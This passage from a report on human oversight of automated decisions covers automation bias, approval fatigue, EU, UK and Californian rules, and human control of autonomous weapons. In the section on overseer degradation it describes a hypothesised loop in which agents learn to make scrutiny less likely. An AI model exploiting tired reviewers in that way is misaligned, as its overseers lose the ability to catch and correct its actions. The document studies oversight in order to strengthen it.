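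Seeing the system's output first can also distort what a careful person notices. A judge who first sees a defendant's high risk score may pay more attention to facts that fit it. This effect, called anchoring, can influence people who believe they are reviewing the case independently.

Supervisors can lose focus when too little happens, but approval fatigue comes from too many requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve an agent's steps so often that they stop paying close attention to them. Automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users may partly be a response to this fatigue, though it may also reflect justified trust.

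These problems need different remedies. Shorter shifts should help people stay vigilant, but a well-rested analyst can still defer to the score. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but they could make it harder to stay vigilant if almost nothing happens between them.

### Wanting to prevent the harm

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reports the largest of these experiments. It tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory recommendations. In Italy and Germany, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a generic AI that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

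Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI's advice as the fair AI's, and human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed 55% of the advice, regardless of bias. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

The 55% agreement rate is weak evidence of automation bias, because someone who chooses between two candidates and ignores the AI completely will still agree with it about half the time. The rate is therefore compatible with what EU Policy Lab (2024) reported earlier, that the participants "largely ignored AI advice". The clearer finding is that people did not treat discriminatory advice differently from fair advice.

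Lack of knowledge is one possible reason, since discrimination is a pattern across many cases and may not be visible in a single recommendation. Another is the participants' intentions. According to the European Commission's summary of the report, interviews with some participants showed that they put their company's interests before fairness. Sterz and colleagues warn of this kind of role conflict. A manager who has to hire the best candidates and also prevent unfairness may neglect the second duty when she thinks the two conflict.

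AI advice influenced people more in a University of Washington experiment than in the European study. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and participants' choices tended to mirror the bias in the advice. A participant has no professional reason to resist a suggestion when candidates are equally good, which may explain the stronger effect.

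### Whether people and AI do better together

Synergy, the most demanding of Gaube and colleagues' three aims, seems to be uncommon. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and others found that teams of people and AI performed worse on average. Although Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise this as worse "than either alone", it is best read as worse than the better of the two alone. On that reading, a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In that case, the person helps only if she prevents harms that the experiment's performance measure leaves out.

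Human supervision sometimes succeeds despite the average result. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators did identify errors by automated systems, and describe the overall evidence as mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues review later studies of agents, which found that systems with human involvement performed better than fully autonomous ones. Those agents were still poor at many tasks, which left more for a person to correct, so the advantage may shrink as agents improve.

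There is much less evidence from the industries where failures are most dangerous. For *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues searched for empirical studies involving a system's intended users in fields such as aviation, energy and healthcare. Only 13 of 481 articles qualified. The most common measures were subjective, such as users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, which don't show whether users catch a system's mistakes.

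### Green's case against oversight requirements

If people are unreliable supervisors, laws that rely on them may do more harm than good. Ben Green made this argument in 2022 after analysing 41 policy documents from around the world. It can be set out in four steps, drawing on Sterz and colleagues' account:

1. Many policies limit fully automated decisions or insist on human discretion, in the hope of protecting people from flawed systems.
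2. The evidence suggests that people often can't provide this protection.
3. The requirement nevertheless makes flawed systems look acceptable, and so legitimises them.
4. Institutions should therefore have evidence that people can oversee a system before they rely on them to do so.

The experiments on discriminatory advice and computer-use agents support the second step, but the evidence is too mixed to support a claim stronger than "often". The arrangement is also odd because, as Sterz and colleagues observe, organisations introduce many AI systems to overcome the limits of human judgement and then appoint the same fallible humans to supervise them.

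The third step is a claim about how officials and the public react, and experiments on supervisors don't test it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks much the same question, whether oversight adds something meaningful or merely convinces people to trust AI. Researchers could test the claim by describing an inaccurate system to two groups, mentioning a human reviewer to only one, and comparing how readily each group accepts the system. Robodebt is a partial counterexample. It had a phase with no meaningful human intervention, which shows that a flawed system doesn't always need a nominal supervisor to survive.

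The fourth step holds even if the third is wrong, because an ineffective safeguard is a poor reason to deploy a dangerous system whether or not it misleads anyone. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) similarly concludes that deployers should use human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the given case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) also warns that adding a human doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

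The sensible reading of this conclusion is that a deployer without evidence that its reviewers work needs other safeguards or shouldn't deploy the system. A deployer could misuse the conclusion to justify removing its reviewers, which would leave a high-risk system with even less protection. It can collect the evidence before a disaster happens by testing its reviewers with planted errors.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

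Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that someone who supervises AI agents gradually loses the attention, judgement and skill that the job requires. (Mitchell and Ghosh also wrote the paper against fully autonomous agents.) The argument appears in a position paper with no experiment of its own, so it matters which steps rest on measurements.

| Step | Evidence | What they infer |
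|---|---|---|
| Supervising agents overloads people | Developers' reports of tedium and distance from the code they review | That this overload makes oversight unreliable in ordinary work |
| The work erodes the skills it needs | Studies of people who use AI for other tasks, including early signs of reduced brain connectivity in essay writers | That supervising an agent has the same effect, and that the effect accumulates |
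| Poor approvals make agents worse | Users prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them | That developers will train agents on tired people's approvals, and agents will learn to make scrutiny less likely |

The first step is plausible and fits what happened in the computer-use study. The second needs more support, because reviewing a task differs from handing it over. A student who lets a model write her essay skips the thinking, but an editor who corrects model-written essays all day may keep much of her skill. Whether supervising agents is more like the student's case or the editor's probably depends on how closely the person reads the agents' work.

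The claim that oversight wears people down over time covers several kinds of loss. Fatigue passes after a rest, faded skills return with practice, and a novice who has always relied on an agent may never have learned the skills. Only the last two support the claim. A good test would measure how many planted errors people catch before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare their results with those of colleagues who did the same work by hand.

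The third step is a feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe as potential. An alert supervisor may withhold approval from a questionable plan, while a tired one may approve it because the explanation reads well. If the developer treats both responses as honest judgements, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer wants careful approval but trains the system to win approval of any kind.

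They also answer objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a longer plan is running. This explains why adapting would be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it. Claude Code's more experienced users interrupted it more often, which may mean some are learning when to step in.

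Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers align AI systems better with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes progress nobody has demonstrated. They add that training on human preferences can't solve the problem by itself if the people giving those preferences no longer check carefully.

An agent that runs unattended and never asks for permission can't cause approval fatigue, but its supervisor gets almost no practice. Bainbridge's older argument is therefore more relevant to low-contact systems. Together with the argument about approval fatigue, it suggests that either too much or too little contact can make supervision worse.

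### Possible remedies

There is only modest evidence that better interfaces, the most obvious remedy, improve supervision. The redesigned display in the computer-use study saved time but did not help people catch more wrong answers, and the tutors' new interface made their work more pleasant but did not give them more influence. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents require more than a human in the loop, and they discuss auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering as separate practices. An interface that supports one of these may not help much with another.

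Deliberate friction slows a person down at the moment of decision. A bank could ask its analysts to record their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to partly counter anchoring, although users accept such systems less readily. But if analysts have to write a report only when they overrule the model, agreeing with it becomes easier, and some may let through recommendations they believe are wrong.

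Rotating staff addresses fatigue and loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and moving people between work with and without AI so that they keep practising. If people can watch effectively for only half an hour, a deployer that needs continuous supervision has to pay for several people. This removes some of the savings from automation, which may be why organisations are tempted to skip rotation.

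A deployer can also ask people to intervene less often and choose better when to ask them. Agents can group related actions for a single review, and software can check whatever doesn't require human judgement. In conformal prediction, a promising method, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this made the joint decisions of person and system more accurate for certain tasks.

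If the method gives each set a 95% probability of containing the right answer, about one set in twenty may still omit it, and a person who can choose only from the set can't correct that. If the set contains only one answer and it is wrong, she won't see the case at all. The deployer therefore still has to review a sample of the decisions that the system made alone.

Deployers can plant errors to test whether any of these measures work. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving supervisors who miss planted errors a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could turn into a performance score. Supervisors would then have a reason to look for the planted errors rather than the real ones. A deployer can reduce this risk by reporting results for the whole team and regularly changing the kinds of error it plants.

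## Legal tests of human involvement

Few laws require a deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The main test in data protection law is whether a person took part in a decision, which is easier to establish and to fake. The EU's AI Act instead requires that people be able to supervise certain systems effectively.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these rules. A bank's software scores loan applications, approves the good ones by itself and marks the rest for refusal. A credit officer must confirm each refusal before it goes out, which makes her a gate. She receives 300 proposed refusals a day, confirms 294 of them (98%) after about twenty seconds each, and reverses the other six.

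The 98% confirmation rate doesn't prove that she is rubber-stamping. The rate would be the same if the software wrongly refused six applicants a day and she found all six, or if it wrongly refused thirty and she caught a fifth of them at most. The twenty seconds are stronger evidence, because that is enough time to read a score and a line or two of reasons, but hardly enough to read an applicant's bank statements.

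### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out how its Article 22 works in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The article applies if three conditions all hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
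2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether she will repay a loan).
3. It has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The article is worded as a right, but the CJEU read it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

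Article 22 doesn't define "solely". Regulators have long rejected the literal reading, under which a single click by the credit officer would take every refusal outside the article. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under this guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply the automated recommendation. They need to weigh it up and interpret it, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. The officer has the authority, since she reverses six refusals a day, but it is doubtful that she weighs up the other 294.

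Uber, which allegedly had even less human involvement, received the largest penalty discussed here. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 in August 2026 (Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*). According to the authority, Uber's software automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low between 2018 and 2022. The authority accepted that Uber could have people review such decisions, but said a review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and found that Uber's reviews did not meet this standard (Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*). Uber strongly disagrees with the findings and has appealed.

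The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), so ignoring Article 22 can be expensive. Enforcement is also slow. The drivers complained in 2020, so a driver who lost her income that year would have waited six years for a decision that is still not final.

### When the score is the decision

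The SCHUFA judgment concerns a different form of human involvement. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks and other firms with scores predicting whether consumers will pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

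SCHUFA knew how it had calculated OQ's score but claimed not to have made any decision, while the lender had made the decision but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. If the CJEU had accepted SCHUFA's argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The court saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 by splitting the scoring from the decision. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Producing such a score is therefore prohibited unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

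The CJEU based its conclusion about strong influence on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on this description rather than establishing the facts itself. The CJEU gave no percentage at which influence becomes strong, and it didn't examine what anyone at the bank did with the scores. Nobody disputed that the scoring was fully automated.

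Suppose the credit officer's bank buys its scores from an agency, and the software marks an application for refusal whenever the score is too low. She then confirms 98% of these refusals, which seems very close to "almost all cases". The agency would probably be making automated decisions despite her involvement. This might be true even if she were more careful. If she spent an hour on each file and still refused 98% of applicants with low scores, the score could have played a determining role, or she could have agreed with it on independent grounds. A court would have to examine her reasons to find out which.

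The judgment is less clear about a bank that uses its own model. The CJEU's argument about circumvention refers to cases with three parties, and such a bank can't claim that somebody else holds the information. The applicant would probably argue instead that the refusal itself was solely automated because the officer's review was a formality.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK has now written that argument into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for police and other law-enforcement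 bodies, has the same test but counts a legal effect only if it is adverse.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
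- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

A human reviewer should consider every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because they miss some people's cases. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

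This excludes most ways people supervise low-contact systems. Someone who sets limits beforehand and adjusts them every month acts too early to be involved in any individual decision, and someone who samples last week's decisions acts too late. A supervisor with an hour to veto each decision can act in time, but she would still have to consider each one. An organisation can therefore supervise its software well and still make solely automated decisions. That seems right for a test of what happened in one person's case, as long as it isn't used to judge whether the system is supervised.

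The ICO also published a report on recruitment, with a case similar to the credit officer's. *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software rates job candidates green, amber or red. He has been trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. Most employers it dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that these employers were in practice using the tools to make decisions.

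By this standard, the officer's 294 confirmed refusals are probably solely automated, even though she has the necessary authority and acts at the right time. Her involvement may well be meaningful in the six applications she saves from refusal. The ICO accepts that involvement can vary like this within a single process. This is awkward for the bank, because the legal status of a refusal would depend on how closely the officer happened to read it. The simplest solution is to treat all the refusals as automated.

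In the UK, the bank can rely on its legitimate interests to automate refusals, which the EU doesn't allow. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the reform turned "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards". If the bank does automate refusals, it has to tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

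An applicant may be better off with an openly automated refusal than with a twenty-second review, because these safeguards no longer apply if the bank successfully claims that the officer was meaningfully involved. A deployer in the EU has a stronger reason to make that claim, because it would otherwise face a prohibition rather than a set of duties. But the UK's approach makes it easier to remove people from decisions, and the safeguards then help only those who use them. A person who doesn't understand the notice, or who urgently needs a loan and goes elsewhere, will never get a human review.

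The draft may also have a loophole. The ICO doesn't regard a system as making a decision if it only applies a rule a person has set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. It contrasts this with software that evaluates a prospective tenant's history and behaviour. Robodebt falls in between, because its software applied a fixed rule to personal data to work out what somebody owed. A government could argue that officials made the decision when they wrote the rule. The final guidance should rule out that argument when the result is a debt.

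Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in August 2026. The ICO must also produce a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account in relevant proceedings. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents in October 2026 and suggested that deployers register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. Registration would at least expose cases such as an invoice agent whose owner left in May.

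### California's three conditions

Rules from California's privacy regulator on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include granting or denying loans, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, she must:

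1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The credit officer has trouble meeting the second condition. She may know exactly what a score of 480 means and be free to ignore it, but if she looks at nothing else, she hasn't analysed the other relevant information. Twenty seconds is almost certainly too short to do that for an ordinary loan application, though it might be enough where the only other relevant fact is a missing signature.

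An earlier draft of the rules would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, which resembles the CJEU's approach to a score on which a lender draws strongly. The final version dropped this provision, so a Californian business can base its decisions mainly on a score as long as a person actually analyses each case.

If nobody does, the business has to notify people before it uses the technology on them, explain its use on request, and generally let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. These rules would apply fully to a landlord who rejects tenants by software, for example. They may not help many loan applicants, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

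### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates a system according to its purpose and risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As appropriate, they must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

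- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

These duties fall mostly on the provider, who must build the measures into the system or specify what the deployer should do. A separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to look at each decision.

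The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of people in a railway station with a list of suspects. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer recognises 60% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 16%. Their errors probably aren't independent, since both look at the same blurred picture and perhaps the same similarity score, in which case the real figure would be between 16% and 40%.

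The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large gap because a false match can do the most damage in these areas. The rule also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

Many low-contact systems fall outside Article 14 because it applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act limits to those that have a listed use or are part of certain regulated products.

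| System | Does Article 14 apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | It is a listed use |
| Detection of card fraud | Generally no | The entry on credit scoring excludes the detection of financial fraud |
| Electricity grid controller | Only if it is a safety component | The list covers safety components of critical infrastructure |
| Data-centre cooling that saves energy | Probably not | Its purpose is efficiency, although a safety component in the same building could be high-risk |
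| Emergency braking in a car | Not directly | Cars come under separate EU vehicle law |
| Order routing, video compression | No | Neither is a listed use |
| Coding agent left to run overnight | No, unless it serves a listed use | The Act looks at the system's purpose |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Probably not | The Act isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people |

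By the same reasoning, MCAS and Knight Capital's order router would probably have fallen outside the Act too. The Act is about AI, so leaving conventional software to other laws is not a serious flaw. But the list shows that being outside Article 14 is poor evidence that a system can safely run without supervision. An overnight coding agent with access to a company's customer database may be more dangerous than some systems on the list.

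Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. A system on the market before the duties apply generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly, so a bank that keeps its old model unchanged may avoid them for some time.

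One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing, were not ready. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the standard on human oversight was still a draft when the Commission proposed the postponement that November. Until a standard is available, providers have to decide for themselves what "effectively" means.

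A compliant system might show the credit officer the main reasons for each refusal, warn her about cases unlike those in the training data, and let her reverse a refusal or suspend the software. If she spends only twenty seconds on each case, that wouldn't by itself put the provider in breach. It would raise doubts about whether the bank is giving her the support it must give its overseers, particularly if it sets her a quota that leaves no time for slower reviews.

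### Whether Article 14 protects people better

Baum and Laux argue that good supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than the participation that Article 22 seems to demand. They say that Article 22, as worded, concerns whether a human was present in the decision chain, so a perfunctory human check can satisfy it. Article 14 requires someone who is prepared and able to intervene.

The credit officer illustrates their point. Suppose an error in the payroll data makes the software start refusing everyone paid by a particular employer. The officer sees one file at a time, each with a plausible reason for refusal, and confirms every refusal. A colleague who reviews monthly figures might notice the pattern and suspend the software. This colleague has never approved a refusal, so she contributes nothing to the bank's defence under Article 22, but she could protect far more applicants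 than the officer does.

Another argument for the oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act is that a bank can't avoid them by involving a person. A credit-scoring system is high-risk because of its purpose, however carefully an officer reads each file. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a bank can avoid the rule by involving a person in the decision, which gives it a reason to do so as cheaply as possible.

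In practice, though, the comparison understates what Article 22 requires. Regulators don't accept a human's mere presence as involvement, and after SCHUFA a score can be an automated decision even if a bank employee is involved afterwards. Baum and Laux limit their point to the article's wording and mention the judgment themselves. Regulators and a court have made the gap between the two provisions narrower than the wording suggests.

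Article 22 also gives the applicant a personal right to have somebody look at her case and to contest the result, whereas Article 14 imposes duties on companies. If the officer's colleague finds the payroll error in March, that does little for someone who lost a house purchase in January. The AI Act includes a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but that right doesn't itself provide a remedy. Article 22 already applies, and it covers ordinary software as well as AI, so it could reach a scheme like Robodebt.

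Baum and Laux seem right about errors that affect many cases, and about harms that involve no personal data, such as a blackout. For a single wrong refusal, Article 22 is the better protection. A lender in the EU will have to comply with both rules from December 2027. It would be a mistake to assign one person to satisfy them, because an officer who has to clear 300 refusals a day is badly placed to notice a fault in the software behind them.

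### Oversight as an empty procedure

Both kinds of rule can be criticized on the grounds that companies will comply only on paper. Slosser and colleagues made this criticism of the version of Article 14 that the Commission proposed in 2021. The proposal did not specify when a system counts as understandable, when its output counts as interpretable, or when a person should override it. The final text is more detailed but still sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch.

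The ICO's findings on recruitment give the criticism some empirical support. Employers had dashboards, written instructions and managers involved in the process, but they couldn't consistently show how they prevented those managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

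But the same findings weaken the strongest version of the criticism. The ICO looked beyond the formal procedure and concluded that the involvement wasn't meaningful, and the Dutch authority did much the same with Uber. A legal test is empty only if nobody checks how companies apply it. The records that the ICO wants organisations to keep could make checking easier. A log of 294 confirmations at twenty seconds each is much better evidence for an applicant than a policy that an officer reviews every refusal.

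Records can become a formality too, because any figure that is easy to collect is also fairly easy to produce without better judgement. If the bank learns that regulators distrust short reviews, it can program the screen to stay open for three minutes, whether or not the officer is reading it. It could also ask her to reverse 5% of refusals, and she might pick them at random.

Slosser and colleagues' own proposal is more promising: processing cases on parallel human and automated tracks, with "built in blindness". The bank could give an officer some applications without the software's verdict, let her decide them at her own pace, and compare the results. If she would have lent to 15% of the applicants whom the software refuses, while the officer who sees the verdicts reverses only 2% of refusals, the bank learns that those reviews change much less than independent judgement would. The bank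 still wouldn't know who was right, because the software may predict defaults better than either officer. A regulator could ask for such a comparison under the existing rules, since it helps show whether the review has any real influence on the outcome.

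## Meaningful human control in the debate on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its oversight rules don't cover weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the UN for more than a decade, and much of the argument has been about whether they need to remain under "meaningful human control".

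### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, credit the group with the principle that humans rather than computers should stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. The principle combines three objections to autonomous weapons:

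- Robots of the near future won't be able to tell combatants from civilians, or judge whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain.
- It is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies.
- When an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, it may be difficult or impossible to hold anyone responsible.

People may want to ban different weapons depending on which of these concerns they hold. The first would no longer apply if the machines became good enough. The second applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon, but it has little force against one that shoots only at missiles. The third depends on whether some commander knew enough to be held responsible for the result. Combining all three concerns in the phrase "meaningful human control" helped the phrase win wide support, and probably also made it vague.

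Supporters preferred "control" to terms such as "in the loop", which they found ambiguous, and to "judgment", which sounded passive. The word "meaningful" was supposed to exclude control that exists only on paper. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in a 2015 primer on the phrase, gave the example of a person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The weapon can't fire without her, but she has no information to judge by. They asked for three things: the operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon; she knows enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon has been properly designed and tested, and the operator properly trained.

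Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, a director of Article 36, proposed a similar list in 2016. It consists of predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the possibility of timely intervention, and accountability. On both lists, much of the control comes from work that engineers and trainers finish long before anyone switches the weapon on.

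Scholars still disagree about how close to the moment of firing a person has to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the legal scholar Roorda thinks NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing weapons can preserve meaningful human control. O'Connell and Asaro insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, which would rule out many weapons that Roorda could accept.

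### The American and Red Cross formulas

The US Department of Defense uses a different phrase. Its directive 3000.09, in the version of 25 January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive distinguishes classes of weapon by what the operator does:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
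- An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator once it is active.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but its operator can override it, so she is on the loop.

Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment reserved for the operator. The directive bans none of the classes. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for certain defensive systems. A weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or request more input.

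American officials have called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. The United States also argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise no judgement, if she approved its recommendations by reflex. Horowitz and Scharre used nearly the same example to explain why control must be meaningful. Both sides reject approval by reflex, so the choice between "control" and "judgment" matters less than who decides how much of either is enough. The directive leaves that decision to the department that wants to use the weapon.

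The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, prefers specific limits to a general standard. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. It recommended using other autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, and limiting their types of target and the duration, area and scale of their use. It also called for human supervisors who can intervene in time.

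The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons should attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be back on its ordinary route by the time the weapon finds it. A tank's status is much less likely to change between the commander's decision and the strike.

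The reason for the ban on targeting people is a similar difficulty. A soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender when the weapon reaches him, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that armed groups or criminals might acquire these weapons, and that police might adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

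### A gun that fires faster than a person can decide

Suppose a radar-guided gun protects a military base from rockets. The radar detects a rocket 3 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and the gun has to destroy it before it comes within 1 kilometre. That leaves less than seven seconds. If the gun needs four seconds to track the rocket and aim, an operator has less than three seconds to decide. If five rockets arrive together and she considers them one at a time, she has about half a second for each.

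The base commander therefore puts the gun in automatic mode at 8 p.m. and sets limits. It may fire only at objects whose size, speed and path match those of a rocket heading for the base. It switches off at 6 a.m., or after 20 engagements, unless somebody renews the order. An operator watches the screen all night and can stop the gun.

| Formula | Decisions before operation | Decisions during operation | Is the gun allowed? |
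|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as O'Connell and Asaro read it | Planning, as for any attack | A person starts each attack | No, unless the order at 8 p.m. counts as starting the attack |
| Meaningful human control, as Horowitz and Scharre read it | Testing, training and an informed decision to use the weapon | Not necessarily any for each shot | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Testing, limits on time and area, senior review of many weapons | The operator can override a supervised weapon | Yes, without senior review, if it defends a staffed base against objects |
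| The ICRC's position | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situation | Supervision, intervention and deactivation | Yes, if no civilians are present |

In this case, adding an approval button would formally satisfy the strictest formula, but an operator with half a second per rocket would press the button by reflex, which the word "meaningful" was supposed to rule out. If she took longer, the rockets would hit the people on the base. A supporter of the formula could answer that the order at 8 p.m. was the decision to attack, but then a person's decision can be ten hours old and still count as "near-time".

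The other formulas allow the gun mainly because of what the commander decided in the evening. Her decision is still sound at 3 a.m. because the facts behind it are unlikely to change. A rocket heading for the base is a threat whenever it arrives. The operator's part is small but useful. She can't assess each rocket, but she can stop the gun if it starts firing at birds or if headquarters calls to say a medical helicopter is coming.

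If the base is beside a civilian airport, the same limits protect people less well, because one misread radar track could lead the gun to fire on an airliner. If the commander leaves the gun on for six months, a civilian airport may open nearby after she has set the limits. If engineers adapt the gun to fire at anyone who approaches the fence, she can't know at 8 p.m. whether the person who comes at 3 a.m. will be an attacker, a shepherd or a soldier with his hands up. The ICRC would ban this anti-personnel version. The directive would require a senior review but could permit it. In most places, this version would fail Horowitz and Scharre's test, because nobody would have enough information to ensure that a particular attack was lawful.

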